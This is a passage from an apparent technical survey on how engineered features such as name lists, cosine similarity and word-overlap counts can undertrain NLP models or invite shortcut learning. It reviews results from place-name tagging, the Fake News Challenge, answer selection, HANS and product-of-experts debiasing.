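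Each model was tested on three test sets. The original test set came from the same source as the training data. The unseen test set used the original requests, but with every word in a place name replaced by a special token for unknown words. This removed dictionary matches and familiar names but left the rest of each request unchanged. In the third test set, every place was in the dictionary but none had occurred in training.

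The table gives F1 scores for places. "Hidden" refers to Xu and Sarikaya's remedy, which hides the features based on the place name in a random 25% of cases during training.

| Dictionary coverage | Unseen | Original | In dictionary | Unseen, hidden | Original, hidden | In dictionary, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.4 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| 25% | 92.9 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
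| 50% | 89.4 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| 75% | 82.6 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 97.6 |

Without the remedy, the score on unseen places fell from 94.4 to 1.3 as the dictionary became complete, while the score on the original test set rose from 96.7 to 98.8. The words around the places stayed the same, and the model with no dictionary had learned to use them well. A designer who looked only at the original test would choose the complete dictionary, even though the resulting model could hardly find a place without the dictionary.

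Most of the fall came between 75% and 100% coverage. At 75%, a quarter of the places in the data had no dictionary match, so learning from context still helped the model somewhat during training, but at 100% it helped very little. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified network was similarly sensitive to how rare the exceptions were.

Xu and Sarikaya trained their CRF with the perceptron algorithm, which probably made the effect sharper because it changes the weights only when the model labels a training example wrongly. Once the dictionary feature gives the right answer, the other weights stop changing, whereas with the logistic loss they would keep changing slowly. The training also used no explicit penalty on large weights, so severe undertraining can happen without one.

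### Hiding the features that give the name away

Xu and Sarikaya call their remedy targeted feature dropout. The designers first decide which kinds of name have too many examples to list, such as people, films or places. Whenever a training example contains such a name, with probability p the algorithm disables the features that depend on the words inside it. In "Text John I'll be late", those features include the dictionary match, the word "John" and the pair "text John". The model then has to label the name from the remaining words. After training, all the features are active.

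With p at 0.25, the score on unseen places stayed at 94.9 even with the complete dictionary, but scores fell by 1.6 points on the original test set and 1.9 on places in the dictionary. At 25% and 50% coverage, the score on the original test set was slightly better than without the remedy. Designers usually have incomplete dictionaries, and for most of these the remedy lowers scores very little.

Even without a name list, a model can rely on the words themselves as it would on list entries. Xu and Sarikaya also trained a CRF without a dictionary on ATIS, a data set of spoken questions about air travel in which nearly every city occurs more than five times. When they replaced the city names with unknown words, the F1 score for destinations fell from 96.98 to 80.66. Targeted dropout raised the score to around 94. Dropping all features at random helped much less, presumably because it hides the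 context as often as the name.

The method may need some care in a neural network. In a linear model, a missing feature adds nothing to the score, but a neural network could learn to treat a blank word as a sign of a name if designers blank only the words inside names.

Twitter taggers had the same problem. *USFD* (2015) reports that several extra lists didn't work well in its system, and cites Smith and Osborne for the point that too many lists lower performance. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Drop-out Conditional Random Fields for Twitter with Huge Mined Gazetteer*, found that very large lists overwhelmed the context features. They used a form of dropout to weaken list features with high weights and reached an F1 score of 69.38, about 4% better than with Smith and Osborne's method.

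### Neural taggers and learned gates

Early neural taggers received list features in much the same form. The network in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) had four on/off inputs, one for each type of name in an 8,000-entry list, and they clearly improved its results. Agarwal and Nenkova later added similar word-by-word signals to a standard neural tagger, and the change in F1 ranged from −0.08 on news to +1.25 on the newer tweets.

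*Improving Neural Named Entity Recognition with Gazetteers* (2020) found that name lists improved tagging even with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and that lists with low coverage did no harm. This fits Xu and Sarikaya's results, in which a sparse dictionary did little damage. But testing a tagger with the lists present can't show how well it would do without them.

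Meng, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *GEMNET*, tried to let the network decide how much to rely on the lists for each word. Their model computes one vector from the text, h_word, and another from the list matches, h_list. A gate then mixes them:

g = σ(θ · [h_word, h_list])
h = g h_word + (1 − g) h_list

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, θ holds learned weights, and g lies between 0 and 1. The prediction depends mostly on the text when g is near 1 and mostly on the lists when g is near 0. The value of g can vary from word to word, whereas simply joining the list features to the text vector gives a list match the same weight for every word.

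Meng and colleagues trained taggers on short, lower-case Wikipedia sentences, with lists of 1.67 million names. BERT scored 87.0 without lists and 84.2 with on/off list features joined to its output. The gated model scored 91.7.

Two-stage training contributed more to this result than the gate did. Meng and colleagues trained their best model in two stages, first the list part alone, with BERT frozen, and then everything together. With ordinary one-stage training, the gated model scored 86.6. A model with the same list vector and two-stage training but no gate scored 91.4, almost as much as the best model.

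The gate helped more on short texts. The two-stage models scored 81.9 with the gate and 76.1 without it on questions, and 70.2 and 59.0 on search queries. BERT without lists scored 57.3 on questions and 37.2 on search queries, so the lists helped a lot when there was little context to learn from. *MultiCoNER* (2022) tested the gated design on a multilingual language model and found an average F1 improvement of 30%. The benefit depended on how many of the names the lists covered.

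The drop from 87.0 to 84.2 isn't clear evidence of undertraining either, because the list features were still available at test time. Meng and colleagues got better evidence by randomly deleting names from the lists, varying coverage between 5% and 95% separately for the training and test data. Results were worst when coverage was high in training and low in testing. When training coverage was low, test coverage made no difference, presumably because the model had learned to ignore the lists.

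The damage was much milder than in Xu and Sarikaya's CRF when the sentences had enough context, but more serious on very short texts. A gate can't fully solve the problem because it learns from the same training data as the rest of the model. If the lists are nearly always right in that data, training does little to make the gate favour the text. Meng and colleagues advise designers who can't be sure their lists will have high coverage in use to train with lower coverage, such as 50%. Hiding list matches at random during training worked about as well.

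### Taggers built on language models

Name lists are still in use. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) notes that they help systems recognise place names. But much of the recent work on large language models tests the models without a list, so the evidence on whether these models would still show the effect is indirect.

Language models need name lists less. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open language models, training them further on labelled examples. The best scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, nearly eight points above Smith and Osborne's best system.

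Zhan and colleagues argue that the models don't rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. When they replaced labels such as "person" with arbitrary letters, the average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. This rules out dependence on the wording of the labels, but a model that learned in earlier training that Healy is a surname could easily learn that the letter B means "person". Associations from earlier training also caused errors much like the one with Healy. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the best model labelled "Permian" a place, although the benchmark's rules put it in the miscellaneous category.

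Results differ on a less familiar text, the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*. In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested taggers on the epic and measured recall, the share of true names that a tagger finds and labels correctly.

| Tagger | Names seen in training | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9% | 8.8% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemma, five examples in the prompt | 59.3% | 26.5% |
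| Gemini 3 Flash, five examples in the prompt | 86.3% | 67.2% |

For Gemma, fine-tuning raised recall by almost 18 points on seen names and by less than one point on unseen names. It seems to have taught the model particular names much more than how to recognise new ones, so the training names worked rather like a list. The two versions of Gemma also used different output formats, so the comparison isn't perfect. The other fine-tuned models had similar gaps, with recall of 81% to 82% on seen names and 22% to 25% on unseen ones.

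Some of the gap has other causes. Sarkar and colleagues deliberately chose test verses with rare names. They also counted a name as unseen if its exact spelling was missing from the training data, although Sanskrit names change form with grammar. Gemini's earlier training data may also have included the epic. Even so, a fine-tuned language model given a nearly complete name list would probably learn to depend on it, since Gemma gained so little on unseen names even without one.

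Models that haven't been fine-tuned for tagging can also give too much weight to what a name looks like. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a mineral or a company, and put them in short texts that fit either reading. GPT-4o recognised 98% of common first names as people but only 10% of names resembling minerals.

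Human volunteers also had difficulty, classifying 33% of a sample of the mineral-like names as people, so the texts gave them few clues. The newer models Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash did far better, finding 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names overall.

Designers can also put a list in the prompt. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (2026) tested this on a related task, labelling the meaningful parts of words in Jungar Tuvan. Partial dictionaries made every model less accurate than no dictionary, and a complete one substantially helped only one model. Undertraining can't explain these results, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The researchers tried only one plain format for the dictionaries and suspect that a better one might work.

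## Cosine similarity and word overlap in text matching

Cosine similarity and counts of shared words compare two whole texts, whereas a name list marks individual words. Designers of text-matching systems often supply such similarity scores. In the 2017 Fake News Challenge, a very simple system that used one cosine similarity score came third out of 50 teams.

### The Fake News Challenge

Each system received a headline and the text of a news article. It had to decide whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed the same claim without taking a position, or was unrelated. The organisers hoped this would become a first step towards detecting fake news automatically.

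*A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers took 300 topics from a project that investigated rumours and paired the articles on each topic with headlines. They created the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics. Of the 75,385 pairs, 72.8% were "unrelated", 17.7% were "discuss", 7.4% were "agree" and 2.0% were "disagree". The test pairs came from 100 topics that did not occur in training.

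Random matching makes the unrelated pairs easy to spot, because two texts on different topics rarely share uncommon words. The third-placed system, from University College London (UCL), took advantage of this. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a small network whose inputs are 5,000 word counts for the headline, 5,000 for the article, and a single cosine similarity. These 10,001 numbers feed a hidden layer of 100 units, then a final layer with one output per label. The word counts are close to raw inputs, although they lose word order.

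UCL's cosine compares TF-IDF vectors, which have one entry per word. TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, and in its basic form the entry for a word is

(number of times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word found in 500 of them gets 0.69 per occurrence, and a word found in 10 gets 4.6. In the dot product, sharing the rarer word once therefore adds about 44 times as much as sharing the common one.

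A high cosine means that the texts share distinctive words. One headline in the data reported that Palestinians were fleeing floods in Gaza because Israel had opened dams. One article supported this and in another Israeli officials denied it, but both mentioned Gaza, Israel, dams and floods. The cosine is good evidence that both articles are related to the headline, but it hardly helps to tell which one disagrees with it.

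### What the scoring rule rewarded

The UCL system's results on the test set follow the same pattern:

| Correct label | Pairs | Labelled correctly | Labelled "discuss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1,903 | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| Disagree | 697 | 6.6% | 51.1% |
| Discuss | 4,464 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Unrelated | 18,349 | 97.9% | 1.8% |

The system's official score was 81.72%, against 82.02% for the winner. Riedel and colleagues credited this score mainly to the system's 96.55% accuracy in separating related from unrelated pairs, and to its choosing "discuss" more or less by default for the related ones.

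A system earned 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether a pair was related, and another 0.75 for giving a related pair the right label. Its official score was the share of the available points it earned. The organisers chose these weights to offset the large number of unrelated pairs, but the weights did not correct for the imbalance among the other three labels.

Based on UCL's published error counts, 64% of the system's 9,521.5 points (out of a possible 11,651.25) came from sorting related from unrelated pairs. What the network had learned about telling the three related labels, "agree", "disagree" and "discuss", apart added two percentage points to its score. If it had answered "discuss" every time it answered "agree" or "disagree", it would still have scored 79.7%, enough for about fifth place.

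Hanselowski and colleagues calculated that a system that perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs and answered "discuss" for every related one would score 83.3%, beating the winner. They proposed averaging the F1 scores for the four labels instead. On that measure, this system scores 0.444, the UCL system 0.583, and the second-placed entry, Athene, 0.604. The new measure moves Athene, Hanselowski's own team, to first place, but the argument against the old measure is sound.

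Five people who labelled 200 of the pairs scored 0.754. They found the related labels difficult and often disagreed with each other about them. For "agree", their combined F1 score was 0.588, not far above the UCL system's 0.479. For "disagree", it was 0.667 against the system's 0.114, so people were much better at identifying disagreement.

### Whether the cosine held the network back

The poor results on "disagree" probably have less to do with the cosine than with how rare that label is, and with word counts that can't show what a "not" applies to. Riedel and colleagues reported no version of their system without the cosine, so their results can't confirm this. But a feature shrinks the gradient only for errors it removes. Once the cosine has shown that a pair is related, the network's probability is still spread across "agree", "disagree" and "discuss", so the gradient for that choice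 stays large. Any undertraining should mostly affect weights that would otherwise learn to detect relatedness from the word counts.

The winning entry gives a rough idea of what a network learns without an overlap score. The team, from Cisco's Talos Intelligence, averaged the predictions of a convolutional network that read the word embeddings of both texts and a decision-tree model that used engineered features, including TF-IDF. When Hanselowski and colleagues tested the two models separately, the trees scored 83.0% on the official measure and the network 50.2%. The averaged predictions scored 82.0%.

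The Talos network's F1 score for unrelated pairs was 0.882, compared with 0.839 for always answering "unrelated". It barely learned to tell whether two texts were about the same thing, even though no engineered feature had weakened its training signal. A better-tuned network might have learned to, but the result is consistent with the difficulty networks have in learning a dot product.

Hanselowski and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which researchers remove part of a model's input to measure how much performance depends on that part. They used Athene's network because it was fast to train and had the best average F1. One of their feature groups combined cosines between averaged word embeddings, computed separately for nouns and verbs, with one other set of features. Given only this group, the network scored 0.964 on unrelated pairs and 0.731 on "discuss", but zero on both "agree" and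 "disagree". This is close to a feature-only baseline, a model given the engineered feature but none of the raw inputs. It shows that similarity features can score well on some classes without information about what the article claims.

But removing that group from the full set of selected features raised the average F1 slightly, from 0.787 to 0.802. The researchers retrained the network each time, so other features could make up for the missing ones. The embedding cosine was therefore replaceable, but the original network may still have relied on it.

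Word and character counts alone reached 0.991 on unrelated pairs. However, these tests used topics that appeared in the training data, so the network could have learned which words belong to which topic. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on that knowledge, which is presumably why it is so useful on new topics.

### New topics and a second corpus

To test the systems on different material, Hanselowski and colleagues adapted a collection of readers' posts from *New York Times* debates on 188 topics. They paired each post with a claim and again created unrelated pairs by random matching. The table shows F1 scores for Athene's network, always trained on the challenge data, with the best feature groups from the ablation.

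| Label | Familiar topics | New topics | Readers' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.722 | 0.530 | 0.321 |
| Disagree | 0.616 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| Discuss | 0.876 | 0.766 | 0.171 |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.906 |

The network seemed to have learned a fair amount about disagreement on familiar topics. Most of this apparent ability disappeared on new topics, while its ability to spot unrelated pairs barely changed. It had probably learned which words went with disagreement on particular topics, much as Shah and colleagues' networks seemed to memorise exceptions, and testing on familiar topics alone would not have revealed this.

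The drop on readers' posts is harder to interpret because "discuss" has a slightly different meaning there, covering any post that supports neither of two opposing claims. Even the score for unrelated pairs is less impressive than it looks, since answering "unrelated" every time would score 0.857.

The UCL system had more trouble when it was trained on readers' posts and tested on the challenge's news articles than in the reverse direction. Its score on unrelated pairs was 0.932 when tested on posts but 0.728 on the articles, worse than always answering "unrelated". The posts average 99 words and the articles 372, so a cut-off that suits the cosines of short posts may be wrong for longer texts. The winning entry, which also used word overlap, scored 0.977 in the same test.

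Both corpora use random unrelated pairs, so neither shows how the systems would handle articles from a search engine, most of which would share words with the headline. One error from the challenge suggests that such articles could mislead them. The predicted label was "agree" for a headline about a doctor who took a selfie while Joan Rivers was unconscious in surgery and an article about a teenager who woke up during a brain operation. The systems also made the opposite mistake, labelling related texts "unrelated" when the texts used different words for the same thing.

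Hanselowski and colleagues tried to fix such errors by adding a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an encoder that reads words in order. They joined its output to the engineered features before the last layers. The average F1 rose only from 0.607 to 0.609, although "disagree" improved from 0.151 to 0.180, a statistically significant gain. The features may have left the encoder undertrained. But the encoder may never have had much to contribute, because it read at most 100 words of each pair and had few examples of disagreement. Testing it without the features would have helped to separate these explanations.

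### Adding overlap after training or during it

Ways of supplying an overlap score are easier to compare in answer selection, the task of matching questions with candidate answers, because researchers have combined similar networks and overlap counts in different ways. Overlap is less useful on the standard TREC benchmark than on the Fake News Challenge, because the benchmark's creators chose candidates partly for the words they shared with the question. A correct answer may also share few words with the question. For example, one correct answer to "When did Amtrak begin operations?" says that Amtrak has not made a profit since it was founded in 1971.

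Yu, Hermann and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Answer Sentence Selection*, built a network that turns the question and the answer into vectors q and a, and gives the probability of a correct match as

p = σ(qᵀ M a + b)

where M is a matrix of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as before. They trained this network first, without any overlap features. They then gave p to a separate logistic regression along with two counts of shared words, one plain and one that gave rarer words more weight. The counts could not undertrain the network, because no gradient from the logistic regression reached it.

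In an extension of their 2015 design, Severyn and Moschitti trained the encoder together with the weights on the overlap counts, so the encoder was not trained on errors that the counts had already removed. They also tested a version that gives each word's embedding five extra trainable numbers whose values depend on whether the word also occurs in the other text.

The table gives the mean average precision of each system on TREC, using the larger training set of 1,229 questions.

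| System | Without overlap | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, counts added after training | 0.569 | 0.711 |
| Severyn and Moschitti, counts added during training | 0.671 | 0.746 |
| Severyn and Moschitti, overlap marked on words | 0.671 | 0.765 |

Yu and colleagues report scores of 0.571 for the plain word-overlap count alone and 0.596 for the weighted count. Their network scored 0.569 alone and 0.711 when combined with the counts, which means each provided information the other lacked. Sequiera and colleagues got 0.650 from plain overlap alone, so the details of counting and evaluation clearly affect the score.

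The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. Severyn and Moschitti point out that the usual evaluation always counts four questions as wrong, and under that rule their best result falls from 0.765 to 0.719. This is hardly better than the two-stage system's 0.711, even though their network processes longer phrases. Joint training may have failed to use some of the stronger encoder's ability, or both systems may have been close to the best score possible on this benchmark. With only 100 test questions, the gap is too small to show which explanation is right.

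Marking which words overlapped worked better than adding overlap counts near the end of the network, and using both was no better than using the marks alone. This may be because the marks pass through the encoder, so learning to use them also trains the encoder. It can then learn that a match matters more in some phrases than in others. But the encoder could also just learn to count the marks, and Severyn and Moschitti did not test how it would behave with the marks blanked out.

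Overlap helped most when training data was scarce. Adding the counts raised the jointly trained network's score by 0.102 with only 94 training questions and by 0.075 with the larger set. On WikiQA, a larger benchmark, the marks added 0.029. These results are consistent with the features partly making up for a comparison that the encoder has too little data to learn.

Sequiera and colleagues provide some evidence that a jointly trained encoder can still learn something useful. They used weighted overlap to rank sentences from a large collection of documents, then had their network reorder the top sentences. Two of the researchers compared the five best answers from each method for 100 questions, without knowing which method was which. One preferred the network's answers to the overlap ranking's by 30 to 17, and the other by 39 to 18. The network's inputs included overlap counts, but the sentences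 it reordered had already scored well on overlap, so it probably used more than the counts to improve their order.

None of these text-matching studies measured damage to the learned representation. Riedel, Hanselowski, Sequiera and their colleagues show that overlap can account for much of a system's score, and Severyn and Moschitti show how much it adds. In *On the Benefit of Incorporating External Features in a Neural Architecture*, Chen, Yulianti and colleagues also found marked gains from giving a simple convolutional network several kinds of hand-built features. To detect damage, researchers would have to train a network with the overlap signal, remove the signal, and compare the result with a network that never had it. Xu and Sarikaya's experiment with place names did this for dictionaries, so it is much stronger evidence of undertraining.

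### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

The cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors has a clear meaning because it compares weighted word counts, but the cosine similarity between learned embeddings may not. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that it can lack a clear meaning in linear recommendation models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly.

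These models start with a table X that has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Training looks for two smaller tables of numbers, A and B, such that

X ≈ X A Bᵀ

The rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. The model's prediction for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings. Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives:

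- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large values.

Let D be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and Bᵀ with D⁻¹Bᵀ stretches or shrinks each dimension of the user embeddings and does the opposite to the items. Since

(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

every prediction stays the same. The objective with the penalty on ABᵀ also stays the same, so training has no reason to prefer one D over another. But the angles between the items change.

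Suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first dimension by 3 moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and raises the cosine to 0.8. Dividing the original first dimension by 3 instead makes the cosine −0.8. The model makes exactly the same recommendations in all three cases, as long as the first dimension of the user embeddings is scaled by the inverse factor.

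In the full-sized version of the model, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items 0. The objective that penalises the two sets of embeddings separately fixes their scale. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the angles between them, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that these cosines are still not necessarily the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, though their proof covers only linear models.

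*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes the ambiguity to the training objective. It argues that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every item embedding at length 1, as many modern text encoders do, but that normalising the embeddings after training does not remove it. The proof misses some special cases. If the only items are the two in the example above, scaled to length 1, stretching one dimension and shrinking the other can keep both lengths at 1 while raising the cosine from 0 to 0.5. A sufficiently varied set of items rules this out, so the advice still seems good.

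A cosine can be uninformative even after normalising. In *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, Nielsen (2026) studied the vectors that a classifier's last layer holds for its possible outputs, such as the possible next words in a language model. She proved that for any two outputs, another model gives the same probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 or −1 between their vectors. Even when all the vectors have a fixed length, a high cosine doesn't guarantee that the two outputs are likely for the same inputs.

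An uninformative cosine may do little harm to a text matcher, since training would give it little weight. A cosine that predicts the labels well is riskier if its embeddings can change. If the designers replace the embedding table with a newly trained version that is just as good at its original task, the cosines could be quite different, but the matcher would still use the weight it learned for the old ones. Keeping the embeddings fixed avoids this, as does retraining the matcher whenever they change.

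A fixed cosine cut-off is also hard to use with some encoders. Models such as BERT can place most texts in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated sentences have high cosines (You, 2025, *Semantics at an Angle*). A rule that accepts anything above 0.8 could accept nearly every pair. Subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding can help, and some larger models hardly have the problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular encoder.

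## Shortcuts that networks find without being given the feature

A network that isn't given an engineered feature may still learn to compute something similar from the raw inputs. This happened with word overlap in a task that involves comparing two sentences.

### Word overlap learned from the text

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 pairs.

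McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI were using simple rules instead of working out what the sentences meant. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence rule, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent rule, it implies any complete phrase or clause it contains.

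To find out, they built a test called HANS. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose words that let any person plausibly do any action, so a model couldn't guess the answer from plausibility. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment".

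The table shows one misleading pair for each rule and the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
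| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but only about 55% on HANS overall, where guessing would score 50%. Three older kinds of network did about as badly. HANS is hard for people too, but they don't make the same mistakes. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailment pairs and 77% on the non-entailment pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

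Few examples in the training data contradict the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

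BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some grasp of sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the information it needed, but that training on MNLI hadn't taught it how to use that information.

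Adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to about 100%, and some of the improvement carried over to other sentences. On short pairs comparing two things, its accuracy where word overlap was misleading rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. The extra data could also create new shortcuts. When the added pairs included passive sentences only as examples of non-entailment, BERT got every passive entailment wrong, and it may have learned that a passive premise signals non-entailment.

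### Later and larger models

More pretraining seems to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was pretrained on much more text. It averaged 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT. They also had a language model suggest superficial patterns that might predict the labels, selected ten, and edited sentences to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six.

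Supplying a better engineered feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models that labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment" after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers added abstract meaning representations (graphs of who does what to whom in a sentence) to the input text, the models labelled about 87% of pairs "non-entailment". Since half the pairs are entailments, the models had mostly switched from one default answer to the other.

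Small models can do poorly on HANS even without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS with a few examples in its prompt. A 50% boost to several parts of the network that process sentence structure raised this to 54.9%. But this model is tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is little evidence about the strongest models.

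*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested larger models by removing all the nouns from sentence pairs and measuring how much of each model's above-chance performance survived. It compared MNLI with ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. The large language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where a model with 7 billion weights kept 68% and one from the same family with 32 billion kept 70%.

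MNLI could have been in the models' training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested them on 368 new pairs. Memorisation can't explain why all eight language models kept more of their performance on new pairs written in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid its usual cues, such as negation in contradictions.

However, a model that can guess the label without nouns may still use the nouns when they are there. The result is better evidence that MNLI contains shortcuts than that large models depend on them. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), although the researchers tested it on only 400 pairs per task.

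### Supplying the shortcut on purpose

If a network will find word overlap anyway, designers can give the overlap signal to a second model and let that model account for it. Two groups published this idea in 2019. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple "bias-only" model on features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise and the cosine distances between words in the two sentences. They then froze this model and trained the main network together with it, using a combination called a product of experts:

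p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main network's probability for each label, b is the bias-only model's, and p̂ is the combined prediction that goes into the loss. Because of the softmax, the formula is equivalent to multiplying p by b for each label and rescaling the products to add up to 1. After training, the designers use only the main network.

Suppose nine of ten pairs with high overlap are entailments, and the main network starts by giving each of the two labels a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, each pair pushes on the network's score with a strength of 0.5, the probability of the wrong label. Nine pairs push towards "entailment" and one pushes the other way, for a net push of 4. The network can therefore reduce its loss by learning that overlap means entailment.

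Now add a bias-only model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for all ten pairs. The combined probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Each of the nine entailments now pushes with a strength of only 0.1, for a total of 0.9, and the exception pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9. These cancel, so the main network can't reduce the loss by learning the overlap rule, but it still can by learning what makes the exception different.

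If the main network learns to give the exception's correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined probability is still only 0.68, because the bias-only model gives that label a low probability. The exception's gradient on the correct label's logit therefore has a magnitude of 0.32, compared with 0.05 if the main network were training alone.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, get the same effect by adding the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities. The main network then learns the residual, which is what the biased model leaves unexplained. They showed that an example provides no gradient if the biased model is certain and correct, and the ordinary gradient if the biased model gives every label the same probability.

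The same shrinking of the training signal left the place-name tagger unable to tag place names without its dictionary. It is useful here because the designers choose a cue whose rule they don't want the network to learn. Smith and Osborne also combined a separately trained name-list model with a second model by multiplying their probabilities, but they kept both at test time because they still wanted to use the lists.

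### Results on HANS

The table shows Clark and colleagues' results for BERT, averaged over eight runs. The first two columns of scores are also averaged over the three HANS rules. Reweighting is a simpler method that weights each training example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.

| Training | Rule right | Rule wrong | HANS overall | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
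| Ordinary | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Product of experts | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% | 83.5% |

The product of experts made BERT much less likely to answer "entailment", but BERT also recognised far fewer true entailments, so the overall gain was only 5.5 points. Reweighting did slightly better. Scores varied a lot between runs, which may also be why this BERT scored higher with ordinary training than McCoy and colleagues' BERT.

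He et al. trained BERT using a biased model based on overlapping words, negation and sentence length. On non-entailment pairs, BERT's F1 score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for the lexical overlap rule, from 0.4 to 41.2 for the subsequence rule, and from 11.9 to 61.0 for the constituent rule. The entailment scores also rose, but accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

One result fits this explanation less well. A biased model that was given only the hypothesis, and so couldn't measure overlap, raised the lexical overlap score to 79.8, higher than the overlap-based model did. It helped much less with the other two rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from focusing training on difficult examples in general.

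Deleting the easy examples worked much worse. When He and colleagues trained BERT only on the pairs that the overlap-based model got wrong, its F1 scores for entailment on HANS were 10.0 or lower, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%. The remaining pairs had trained it to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. The product of experts still gives the easy pairs a little weight, which prevents this reversal.

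A test with a planted cue shows more clearly what the method can do. Clark and colleagues added a symbol to the start of each hypothesis that indicated the correct label 80% of the time in training but was random in the test. Ordinary training scored 69.4%, the product of experts 76.3%, and training with random symbols 78.9%. The product of experts therefore recovered nearly three quarters of the accuracy lost to the misleading symbol.

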